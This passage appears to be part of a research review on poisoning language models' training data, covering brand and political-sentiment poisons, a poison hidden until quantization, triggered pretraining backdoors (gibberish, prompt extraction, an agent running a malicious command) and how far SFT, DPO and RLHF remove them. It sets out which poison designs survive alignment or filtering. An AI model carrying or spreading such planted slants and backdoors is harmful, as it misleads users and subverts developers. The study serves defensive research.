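Measured from the clean model's rate, AutoPoison had between a quarter and two-thirds of the topic-tied poison's effect on sentiment.

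Random instructions weaken the poison because so few of them concern the topic. Only seven of the 52,000 Alpaca instructions mention Biden, so a random sample of 520 would almost certainly contain none (the average is 0.07). If the instruction asks for a pasta recipe, the teacher's answer is unlikely to criticize Biden, so the "poisoned" answer is much like a clean one. Surprisingly, AutoPoison still reached 10.5%, presumably because the teacher brought Biden into some unrelated answers and the model learned from those. Python appears in 131 of the Alpaca instructions, so the sample would contain only one or two, which is consistent with the failure to inject any code.

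The comparison is fair in the number of examples, but unfair because the two attacks have different goals. Yan and colleagues themselves describe AutoPoison as an indiscriminate attack, with a hidden prompt meant to apply to every input. Their own method would do badly at getting McDonald's into answers on every subject. An untriggered poison can also reach more people despite its low success rate. Suppose one question in a thousand is about Biden. A poison that slants 44.5% of those answers affects fewer than one answer in 2,000, while a poison that puts a brand name in 3% of all answers affects 60 in 2,000.

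Attackers can also combine the two approaches. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses language-model agents to generate poisoned examples that train a model to recommend McDonald's when a question contains certain phrases that fit naturally into it. In another of its attacks, the model describes McDonald's as a leading AI company.

These results don't show which kind of poison would better survive later training, because Yan and colleagues tested both straight after the poisoned stage. The McDonald's poison may fade quickly, since clean answers on any subject would train the model against it. The effect of later training on the AutoPoison model that was negative about Biden is harder to predict. Clean answers about pasta would discourage out-of-place remarks about him, but might not change how the model answers a direct question about his policies.

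### Clean training after AutoPoison

Shu and colleagues did not train their poisoned models further, even in the appendices, so their results don't show whether the poison survives later alignment training. *PoisonBench* (2024) also injects brands, but it doesn't answer this question because it poisons the preference data itself.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) did follow the McDonald's poison with clean training in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, but as part of a different attack. People who run models on their own computers often *quantize* them, rounding the weights to save memory. The attack produces a model that seems clean until someone quantizes it.

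The researchers used the 5,200 poisoned examples from AutoPoison to train two small models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. They then trained both on clean answers from the same dataset, but limited how far the weights could move so that quantization, which rounds the weights, would bring the poisoned behaviour back. Before quantization, both models mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of answers, compared with 0.07% for models that had received only the clean training. After quantization, the rate was between 36% and 75%, depending on the model and the quantization method.

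As defined earlier, this poison was hidden rather than removed, but only because the attacker controlled the clean training. In a related test, Egashira and colleagues trained a small coding model to write insecure code, then retrained it without the restriction, and quantization no longer brought the insecure code back. Unrestricted clean training can therefore remove a planted behaviour, at least when the clean examples target it as directly as they did in that test. Preference data collected for general helpfulness would rarely match a poison so closely.

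## What preference and safety training can change in theory

Egashira and colleagues removed insecure code from a model's answers with clean training that only taught the model to imitate good answers. Preference optimization usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an attacker has poisoned the instruction data, the starting model is already poisoned, so the penalty makes the poisoned behavior harder to remove.

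### The two training objectives

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective for RLHF. Training searches for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that π gives to it, and r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the reward model gives the answer. E is the average over training prompts and answers. The reference model, π_ref, is normally the instruction-tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over π's own answers, where π(y | x) is the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a high β keeps π close to π_ref.

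Developers usually train the reward model on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The judge prefers each answer half the time when their rewards are equal, and prefers an answer 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1.

DPO minimizes a loss over the judged pairs:

loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

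The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The loss falls as π makes y_w more likely relative to y_l, with each likelihood measured against the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective, and with ideal data and training the two methods produce the same model.

Besides serving as the reference, the poisoned model provides the starting weights for training, and in RLHF the reward model is often a copy of it with a new output layer. In the original RLHF recipe, it also writes the answers that people compare. This could help the developer, because if the prompts include questions about Joe Biden, those people will see slanted answers beside neutral ones and can reject the slanted ones. A developer who reuses a public preference dataset, with answers from other models, loses that opportunity.

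### How the odds of a slanted answer change

The model that maximizes the RLHF objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training scales the reference model's probability for each answer according to the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a kind of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior.

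Suppose that every slanted answer to a prompt earns reward r_S and every neutral answer earns r_N. Adding up the probabilities of all the slanted answers gives their old share times exp(r_S / β) / Z(x). The neutral answers' share changes in the same way, with r_N in place of r_S. Dividing one by the other cancels Z(x):

odds after = odds before × exp((r_S − r_N) / β)

The odds are the share of slanted answers divided by the share of neutral ones. Yan and colleagues' poisoned model answered 44.5% of the Biden questions negatively, so its odds were 0.445 ÷ 0.555, or 0.80. The table applies the formula to those starting odds, with β = 0.5 and invented rewards.

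| Reward of slanted minus neutral | Judges who prefer the slanted answer | Odds multiplied by | Slanted answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 44.5% |
| −1 | 27% | 0.14 | 9.8% |
| −2.2 | 10% | 0.012 | 1.0% |
| +0.2 | 55% | 1.49 | 54.5% |

If the judges have no preference between slanted and neutral answers, training leaves the poison's effect unchanged. Nine judges in ten would have to prefer the neutral answer to reduce slanted answers to 1%. A slight preference for slanted answers strengthens the poison. A later section covers cases where real rewards favour bias.

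The result also depends heavily on β. With a slant penalty of 1, about 23% of answers end up slanted if β is 1, and less than 0.01% if β is 0.1.

The same formula applies to a clean model, so retention also depends on how often the clean model gives negative answers. Yan and colleagues' clean model was negative in 6% of its answers about OpenAI, and the poisoned model in 72%. A penalty of 1 at β = 0.5 would lower these figures to 0.9% and 25.8%, which is 38% retention. For Biden, where the clean model starts at zero, the same penalty gives 22% retention. The poisoned model's odds of a negative answer about OpenAI are 40 times the clean model's both before and after training, because training multiplies both odds by the same number. In theory, a strong enough penalty can make slanted answers very rare, but the poisoned model will still give them more often than a clean model that had the same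 training.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the KL penalty passes the reference model's bias on to the final model even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing KL with other common measures of distance between models doesn't remove the bias.

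### Uneven rewards and incomplete training

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the reward is constant within each class of answers, and that the training prompts cover the topic.

Constant rewards are unrealistic because slanted answers range from mild to harsh. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula that allows for this. Their subject is the tendency of models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but the result holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. If p is the reference model's share of slanted answers, then

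change in share = p(1 − p) × (m_S − m_N) / Z(x)

Here m_S is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's slanted answers, and m_N is the same average over its neutral ones. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so that a high value means more change. The formula above keeps the convention used so far.)

Suppose half of the slanted answers are harsh and lose 1 point of reward, while the other half are mild and lose nothing. With β at 0.5, the share of slanted answers falls from 44.5% to about 31%, and 88% of those that remain are mild. The training would make the poison less frequent but harder to notice. An attacker who asks for a "subtly" negative tone, as Yan and colleagues did, already gets most of this concealment without the training.

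Because the formula averages exponentials, a few high-scoring answers can outweigh many low-scoring ones. If half of the slanted answers score 1 point above the neutral ones and half score 1 point below, the two groups have the same average reward, but the slanted share still rises to 75%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model almost always or almost never gives slanted answers. The penalty that cuts the rate of slanted answers from 44.5% to 9.8% would cut a 99% rate only to 93%. A poison that almost always works is therefore much harder to train away than one that works about half the time.

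Real training also stops well short of the optimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the time a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was about to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the probability gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

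They trace this to the reference model's place in the DPO loss. Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. Suppose the poisoned model assigns a slanted answer 22,000 times the probability of the neutral one. Ratios this large can arise because the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities. At β = 0.5, the loss on that pair must fall below 0.007 before the neutral answer becomes more likely, so the loss can fall a long way without reversing the order.

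These results suggest that the formula overstates how much ordinary training changes, in either direction. They don't mean that DPO would leave 90% of a poison in place, because reversing the order of two particular texts is a stricter test than reducing how often a model produces slanted answers. DPO can also have effects the formula doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues cite findings that it sometimes makes both answers in a pair less likely, which shifts probability to answers that nobody judged.

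### Training without a reference model

Supervised safety tuning raises the probability of each example answer and has no penalty for moving away from the poisoned starting model. With enough examples on a topic, the best model under this objective answers as the examples do, regardless of what the poison taught it.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two preference methods, SimPO and ORPO, that drop the reference model. Xiao and colleagues propose another, which rewards variety in answers instead of closeness to the reference. At its optimum, the probability of each plausible answer depends only on the reward. Their practical version still uses the reference model to determine which answers count as plausible, so a poison would matter only if it made neutral answers very unlikely.

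All of these methods still start from the poisoned weights, and dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee a larger change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. SimPO moved the models' stances less than DPO did. They attribute this to SimPO's target margin, which leaves little incentive for further change once the preferred answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one.

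### Topics the later data never mention

So far, the calculations have assumed that the later training includes prompts on the poisoned topic, which a general preference dataset might not.

The RLHF objective is an average over the training prompts, and the DPO loss is an average over the judged pairs. If none of these prompts or pairs concerns Biden, the model's answers about him affect neither the objective nor the loss. The simplest argument is that the poison therefore survives, much as the share stays at 44.5% in the row of the table where the rewards are equal.

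But the resemblance is incomplete, because the KL penalty is also an average over the training prompts. On a topic that the prompts never cover, training neither rewards nor penalizes dropping the slant. The formula for the optimum doesn't determine the model's behavior there, so its answers about Biden will depend on how changes made for other prompts spread through the model.

Later training may weaken a planted slant even if it never covers the slanted topic, because a model uses the same parameters to answer questions about Biden and about everything else. If a model is trained to present both sides of the immigration debate, it may also do so for a politician's record. Training for honesty or a more measured style could have a similar effect. The model might also forget the slant as many small updates for other purposes disturb the weights that produce it. Graf and colleagues found that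 clean instruction tuning removed much of a planted brand preference, and forgetting could explain some of that loss.

This kind of spillover can also increase bias. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) gave models an emotional tone by prompting, fine-tuning or changing their internal activity, and found side effects on unrelated behaviour. Even a joyful tone could increase preferential bias and make a model less careful about privacy.

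*Value Drifts* offers evidence for both sides. Bhatia and colleagues tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat or Alpaca, two ordinary instruction datasets, then applied preference optimization. At each stage they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Instruction tuning largely set the models' stances. WildChat, whose answers on these subjects were mostly neutral, made the models more neutral, while Alpaca made them more supportive.

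Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference optimization on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, caused "minimal to no value drift". The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differed mainly in style and rarely in stance. This supports the argument that a slant persists when the later training data contains nothing that opposes it.

However, some of the reported shifts are fairly large. After training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO. With DPO, support rose by only 1 point, but opposition rose by 10. The share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points for every combination of the three subjects and three algorithms in the table. General preference training can evidently move a model's stance even when the preference pairs hardly differ in stance,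 but it didn't make the answers more balanced in these runs.

The experiment involved no poison, and the preference data had some coverage of its subjects. It tests what happens when the data covers a topic without opposing the slant, which differs slightly from the case where the topic never comes up.

### A test with edited weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a behaviour survives later training that hardly opposes it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, they edited a model's weights to change a behaviour, then gave the model routine further training that wasn't designed to undo the edit.

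*Activation steering* relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to a direction in a model's internal activity. To find the direction for refusal, the researchers compared the average activity on harmful and harmless requests. They then built the change into the weights. If d is the direction, as a vector of length 1, and W is one of the weight matrices that write to the model's internal state, the edited matrix is

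W′ = W − a × d dᵀ W

With a = 1, the matrix's output no longer has any component along d. Smaller values of a weaken the signal without removing it, and adding instead of subtracting strengthens it. Glass and colleagues used subtraction to stop models from refusing harmful requests, and addition to make their answers shorter when a prompt asked for brevity.

The researchers applied each edit to five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained each edited model with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or RLHF, updating all the weights. The SFT used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The RLHF used PPO on prompts from HH-RLHF, with a separate reward model that gave low scores to harmful answers. Neither dataset contained much that directly opposed short answers.

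The table shows how much of each edit's effect on behaviour remained. A figure of 0% means behaviour returned to its level before the edit, and a figure above 100% means the effect grew.

| Model | Refusal edit, after SFT | Refusal edit, after RLHF | Brevity edit, after SFT | Brevity edit, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
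| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Mean | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

These percentages compare each edited model with the original before any further training. For two of the four cases, an appendix gives results for unedited models after the same training, so we can apply the retention formula. For the refusal edit after SFT, average retention is 38% instead of 31%. SOLAR's figure changes most, from −4% to 30%, because SFT also made the unedited SOLAR refuse more often. For the brevity edit after RLHF, the average falls from 103% to 86%, because RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers too.

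Glass and colleagues conclude that behaviour reverts more when the training opposes it more strongly. About 260 refusals among 262,144 examples were enough to undo most of the refusal edit, while the brevity edit, which the data opposed less, mostly survived in the three Llama models. This supports the coverage argument, but it also suggests that little opposing data may be needed. Refusals made up about 0.1% of OpenOrca, roughly seven times the share of the original Alpaca data that mentions Biden.

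SOLAR fits the explanation less well, because it lost the brevity edit completely under SFT although little in the data opposed it. Qwen3 lost 71% of the effect, but that is only about 10 tokens because its answers were short to begin with. These cases are consistent with the objection that training can change a behaviour it doesn't target. However, every training answer has a length, so even data that never mentions a particular politician always contains some information about brevity.

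The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why both edits survived RLHF. Glass and colleagues set β to 0.001. At the optimum for that value, a reward lead of just 0.01 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response by 22,000. Training, which ran for about 420 steps at a tenth of the peak learning rate used for SFT, must have stopped far short of that optimum. The edited models also refused at most 12% of harmful requests, so the reward model had few refusals to reward. Glass and colleagues caution that RLHF and SFT used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better than SFT.

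Further training left the edit almost entirely in the weights, reversing at most 0.79% of it in any run. The amount reversed along the steering direction did not correlate significantly with how far the behaviour reverted, so the models apparently began refusing again through some other mechanism. Inspecting the weights would therefore not show whether an edit still works. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering along the same direction again would have no effect once the behaviour has reverted, but they didn't test this.

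A weight edit is only an analogue of a data poison. Glass and colleagues compute the edit with a formula and apply it along a single direction, whereas a poisoned model learns its slant from examples, through changes that can be spread across all its weights. Later training might disturb those changes more easily than it disturbs the edit, or less easily. The refusal edit also suppresses a behaviour that the models had already learned thoroughly, which may be why so few examples restored it. Neither edit is tied to a subject like Biden, so the experiment can't show what happens to a slant on a topic that the later data never mentions. Glass and colleagues list as a limitation that they made no comparison with behaviours learned through training, which would include a biased-answer poison.

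## Training runs that follow a planted preference through alignment

Two research teams have planted preferences in training data and then put the models through clean alignment training. Both poisoned pretraining rather than instruction tuning, so their poisons had to survive a training stage that the Biden and McDonald's poisons would not go through. But as with poisoned instruction tuning, the models learned the preferences from examples rather than through edits to their weights.

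### A hundred preferences in OLMo models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They followed the recipe for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, but used only 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full training run. The attacker supplied 0.1% of those tokens.

The researchers tried four attacks. The one closest to a biased-answer poison, which they call belief manipulation, has no trigger and covers 100 comparisons. Half are between rival products, such as Fitbit and Garmin watches, and the researchers chose the attacker's favourite at random. The other half are factual, and the attacker always backs the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions and an answer to each question for both sides.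 The researchers put 40 of these questions into the pretraining data as short chats in which the assistant takes the attacker's side, and kept the other 10 for testing.

An attacker who poisons web pages can't know how the developer will mark the user's and assistant's turns in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the poisoned chats only in the formats of five models other than OLMo.

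The clean training began with instruction tuning on OpenAssistant and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, after a safety classifier had removed the unsafe ones. DPO then used the same two datasets. There is no obvious reason why either would contain much about whether Fitbit is better than Garmin, so probably very little of the data opposed the planted preference.

To test for the preference, the researchers gave the model a held-out question and calculated how likely it was to produce each of the two prepared answers. They counted the attack as successful if the attacker's answer was more likely. After alignment, the poisoned models favored the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. The text describes this bias as consistent but gives no figure for it. In one printed sample, the 7-billion-parameter model, after both SFT and DPO, wrote that Texas is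 slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

This shows that a planted preference can outlast SFT and DPO, but not how much of it was lost on the way. A bias of 20 points after alignment could be what remains of 22 points or of 80. Zhang and colleagues didn't score the models before alignment, because attacks on conversations are hard to measure in a model that hasn't yet learned to converse. They give only sample answers from that stage, including one that recommends HP printers over Epson ones. This is a real difficulty for attacks that depend on what the model writes, but comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers doesn't require a conversation. The team planned to release the models from every stage, which would let others measure the bias before alignment.

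### Why the gibberish stayed and the jailbreak did not

The other three attacks in the same experiment used a secret trigger string. They help to show which kinds of behaviour clean training removes.

One attack trained the model to answer with random characters whenever it saw a trigger. After SFT and DPO, some of the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, while their answers to ordinary prompts were as fluent as a clean model's. The attack still worked when the attacker supplied only 0.001% of the pretraining data. Another attack made the model repeat its instructions, which could expose a company's confidential prompt. This attack also survived SFT and DPO, and it worked better in larger models.

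The jailbreak attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after alignment the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues had taken the harmful requests in the poison from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the safety examples for alignment. The alignment data therefore contained safe answers to much the same requests that the poison had answered harmfully. It contained no examples of how to respond to the gibberish trigger, and presumably few or none about printers.

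That fits the idea that a poison fades when later data opposes it, but the jailbreak may also have failed partly because the models never learned it properly. The trigger still changed their behaviour, often making their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may have been unable to write a coherent answer to a harmful request, which is much harder than producing a random string.

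An attack that could survive alignment may never reach the model, because some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages this way, the gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A biased claim is ordinary English, so a good paraphrase preserves it.

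### Measurements before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues reused three of the product comparisons and made the measurement that the earlier study lacked. They poisoned each model with a single preference, for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the attacker's choice, put 40 into the pretraining data and tested the model on the other 20.

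The models were similar to Olmo 3, came in five sizes, and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The later training was clean SFT on the safety and chat parts of Dolci, the instruction dataset made for Olmo 3, and did not include preference optimization.

The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the model's preference for the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage. Each cell gives the effect before and after SFT, with retention in brackets. These poisons imitated a chat, with the labels "User" and "Assistant".

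| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

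At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the effect before SFT was about the same at every model size, but the larger models lost more of it during SFT. Graf and colleagues summarize that retention fell from about 40% to under 15% as model size increased. This fits the results at 0.1% well, but at the lower rates the largest model kept about a fifth of the effect.

In the largest model, adding more poison made little difference to the effect that remained after SFT. Raising the poisoning rate a hundredfold, from the lowest rate to the highest, increased the effect before SFT from 11.2 to 19.0 points, but the effect after SFT was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three rates. In the smallest model, a higher rate still produced a larger effect after SFT.

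The largest model's remaining effect is also small in absolute terms. At the 0.1% rate, it favoured the attacker's company 54.0% of the time after SFT, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. Each score comes from only 60 test questions across the three company pairs, so a difference of two or three points could be noise. The 709-million-parameter model retained less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one at every poisoning rate, but there are too few questions to justify looking for a cause. The large drop from the 65-million-parameter model to the two largest at the 0.1% rate is better supported, because it also appears with other kinds of poisoned text.

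### How the format of the poison mattered

Developers can easily filter out comments that use the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", so Graf and colleagues also tested the same kind of poison with the labels "Q" and "A", and with no labels. All three versions raised the preference for the attacker's company by 17 to 21 points before SFT. The next table shows how much of that increase remained after SFT at the 0.1% rate.

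| Parameters | "User" and "Assistant" | "Q" and "A" | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 7.4 (40%) | 8.1 (45%) | 9.0 (51%) |
| 150 million | 5.6 (28%) | 4.6 (24%) | 7.7 (40%) |
| 260 million | 4.9 (25%) | 4.2 (22%) | 2.0 (10%) |
| 709 million | 0.9 (4%) | 2.8 (16%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 (14%) | 2.2 (11%) | −0.3 (−2%) |

The unlabelled poison survived best in the two smallest models and disappeared in the two largest. Perhaps larger models are better at keeping associations learned from ordinary text out of their chat answers.

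Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format of its own poison, but tested every instruction-tuned model in its new chat format. The drop between the two measurements could therefore reflect forgetting, a failure to transfer between formats, or both. If the preference only failed to transfer, SFT hid it without erasing it, and it might return if someone prompted the tuned model with text in the poison's original format.

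*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* shows how much the format can affect such a comparison. It tested a model whose pretraining had been poisoned so that, when acting as a software agent, it would run a malicious command if a file path contained the word "anthropic". The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model didn't yet know the chat format used in the test. Clean SFT taught it the format, and the attack success rate rose sharply. By the retention formula, clean training would appear to have strengthened the poison, but it probably only made the effect visible in the test.

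### Why the two results differ

Zhang and colleagues present their result as evidence that a planted preference persists through alignment, but in the figures from Graf and colleagues, most of such a preference seems to disappear in larger models. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain the discrepancy.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
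| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion |
| Planted preferences per model | 100 | 1 |
| Poison per preference, as a share of the data | About 0.001% | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Clean training afterwards | SFT, then DPO | SFT |
| Preference scored before that training | No | Yes |

The amount of poison is an unlikely explanation. Judging by the number of models they trained, Zhang and colleagues split a single poisoning budget of 0.1% across all 100 comparisons. Each preference would then have had about 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, which matches the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tried. Graf's 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about half a million tokens of poison at that rate and 52 million at the highest, with little difference in what survived.

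The variety of the poison might matter more than the amount. At the highest rate, the largest model must have seen each of its 40 poisoned examples roughly 20,000 times, so it may have memorized sentences instead of forming a general preference. The agent experiment used far more varied text, with documents on 10,000 topics. When those documents stated the malicious rule as a fact, in 50 styles such as forum answers and manual pages, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command in 92.7% of test cases after all its clean training. When the poison consisted of example conversations, the figure was 3.2%. The authors suggest that clean chats overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief. (A test case counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these figures aren't comparable with the percentages in the other experiments.)

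This finding seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' result that unlabelled text survived poorly in their larger models. But their unlabelled poison was still a question followed by an answer, with only the labels removed. Nobody has tested whether a preference for Boeing would last longer if thousands of varied articles said in passing that Boeing is superior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether anything other than a fixed string can survive so well.

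Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two studies of preferences either. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and the strength of this attack, and in the agent experiment the attack survived better in larger models. After all the clean training, it succeeded in 13.1% of test cases in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

Graf and colleagues used the same SFT settings for every model, including the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower this rate for larger models, so using a single rate may have disrupted the largest models more and contributed to the trend. The amount of SFT data can't explain the trend so easily, because the same data made up a larger share of a small model's training than of a large one's.

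The later training also differed in length and content. Olmo 3's instruction data draws far more on WildChat than on OpenAssistant, so Graf and colleagues may have trained their models on much more ordinary conversation. More updates make forgetting more likely, even if no example mentions the companies. DPO is less likely to be responsible, since only the study that reports persistence included it. In the agent experiment, the factual poison's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after SFT and 91.3% after DPO on safety data.

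The results may not conflict. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after alignment compared with a clean model. A lead of two or three points, like the one left in Graf and colleagues' largest model, could meet that definition if the test had enough questions to detect it. Zhang and colleagues had 1,000 held-out questions, so they could have detected an effect too small to distinguish from noise in Graf and colleagues' smaller test.

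### What a comparison of two answers misses

Both teams judged the models by comparing two prepared answers. For a question x, an answer a⁺ that favours the attacker's choice and an answer a⁻ that favours the rival, the model sides with the attacker if

P(a⁺ | x) > P(a⁻ | x)

The two answers in this test can be identical except that the company names are swapped, so neither has an advantage from its length or style. The test needs no judge, and it works on a model that can't yet hold a conversation.

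A test that checks only which of two prepared answers a model is more likely to give can miss changes in what users read, because the model may write neither answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before alignment a model asked about printers recommends HP in 60% of its answers, recommends Epson in 20%, and says in the rest that the choice depends on the user's needs. Alignment makes it more cautious, so it now recommends HP in 3% of answers and Epson in 1%. The test would show no change because HP is still the more likely recommendation, but users would see the planted HP recommendation one-twentieth as often.

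The test can also overstate a change. If the split between HP and Epson moves from 51–49 to 49–51, the test records a complete reversal that no user would notice.

A model can learn to prefer an attacker's answer without usually writing it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models to give an attacker's chosen answer to certain inputs. The models did so on at least 91.67% of held-out inputs after training on poisoned SFT data, but on at most 30% after training on poisoned DPO data. Further analysis showed that the DPO-trained models had still learned to prefer the poisoned answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily teach it to write the preferred one.

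Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the order of two answers that the starting model ranks wrongly, even though it can still change what the model writes. A ranking test is therefore likely to make a poison look more durable under DPO than users would find it. The Texas answer is evidence that the bias can appear in generated text, but a single sample doesn't show how often it does.

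The order of the companies in the questions is another reason for doubt. In all nine examples that Graf and colleagues print, the attacker's favourite comes first, as in "Which planes do pilots prefer flying, Boeing or Airbus?" A model trained on such questions might learn to favour whichever company is named first. If the test questions follow the same pattern, that tendency would look like a brand preference, and SFT could remove it without affecting any preference for Boeing itself. Zhang and colleagues print questions with the attacker's choice in either position, so their test is less open to this problem.

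### The experiment on instruction tuning

No published experiment appears to have planted an ordinary sentiment or brand poison during instruction tuning, applied clean DPO or RLHF, and measured the bias in poisoned and clean models before and after that alignment step. Related studies don't run this full test. Das and colleagues use both SFT and DPO, but as alternative ways to plant a bias, and their DPO training pairs mark the slanted answer as preferred. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) plants advertising for a fictitious company, Gibble, in one model's instruction data and examines how it spreads to a second model that learns from the first.

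The closest test is in *Alignment Tampering* by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026). They planted a bias in a model through supervised fine-tuning, then collected honest judgments of its answers. When they trained the model on those judgments, the bias became much stronger.

In their main content injection experiment, the injected word was "AI" and the trigger was the common phrase "can you". For prompts containing the trigger, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on good answers that used "AI" and poor answers that didn't. The trained model used the word in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

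For the preference data, this model generated four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. They then trained the model with DPO, or with PPO using a reward model trained on the same pairs. On 500 test prompts, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 19.4% to nearly 100% under both methods. Judging by the rates above, only about a quarter of those prompts would have contained the trigger phrase, so the bias had also spread to prompts without it.

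When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it wasn't rewarding the keyword itself. But in the preference data, the answers with the keyword were usually better for other reasons. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. With human judges, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. Because a preference label records which answer was chosen but not why, the training reinforced the keyword along with the quality.

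Hahm and colleagues give no figure for an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B put through the same process, so the exact retention is unknown. Two clean models of other types used the keyword in 10% and 11% of their answers. If the rate for a clean Qwen2.5-7B is similar, the poison accounted for only about 9 of the original 19.4 percentage points, and retention was far above 100%.

Having people compare the model's own answers helped the attacker here, because the model offered a good answer with the keyword or a bad one without it. A developer might otherwise expect some protection from such comparisons, since people can reject slanted answers. Hahm and colleagues constructed all the data in their SFT stages, including the poor neutral answers. An attacker who supplies a small part of a dataset would find this harder to arrange, but could write unusually good slanted answers and rely on other contributors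 to supply mediocre neutral ones.

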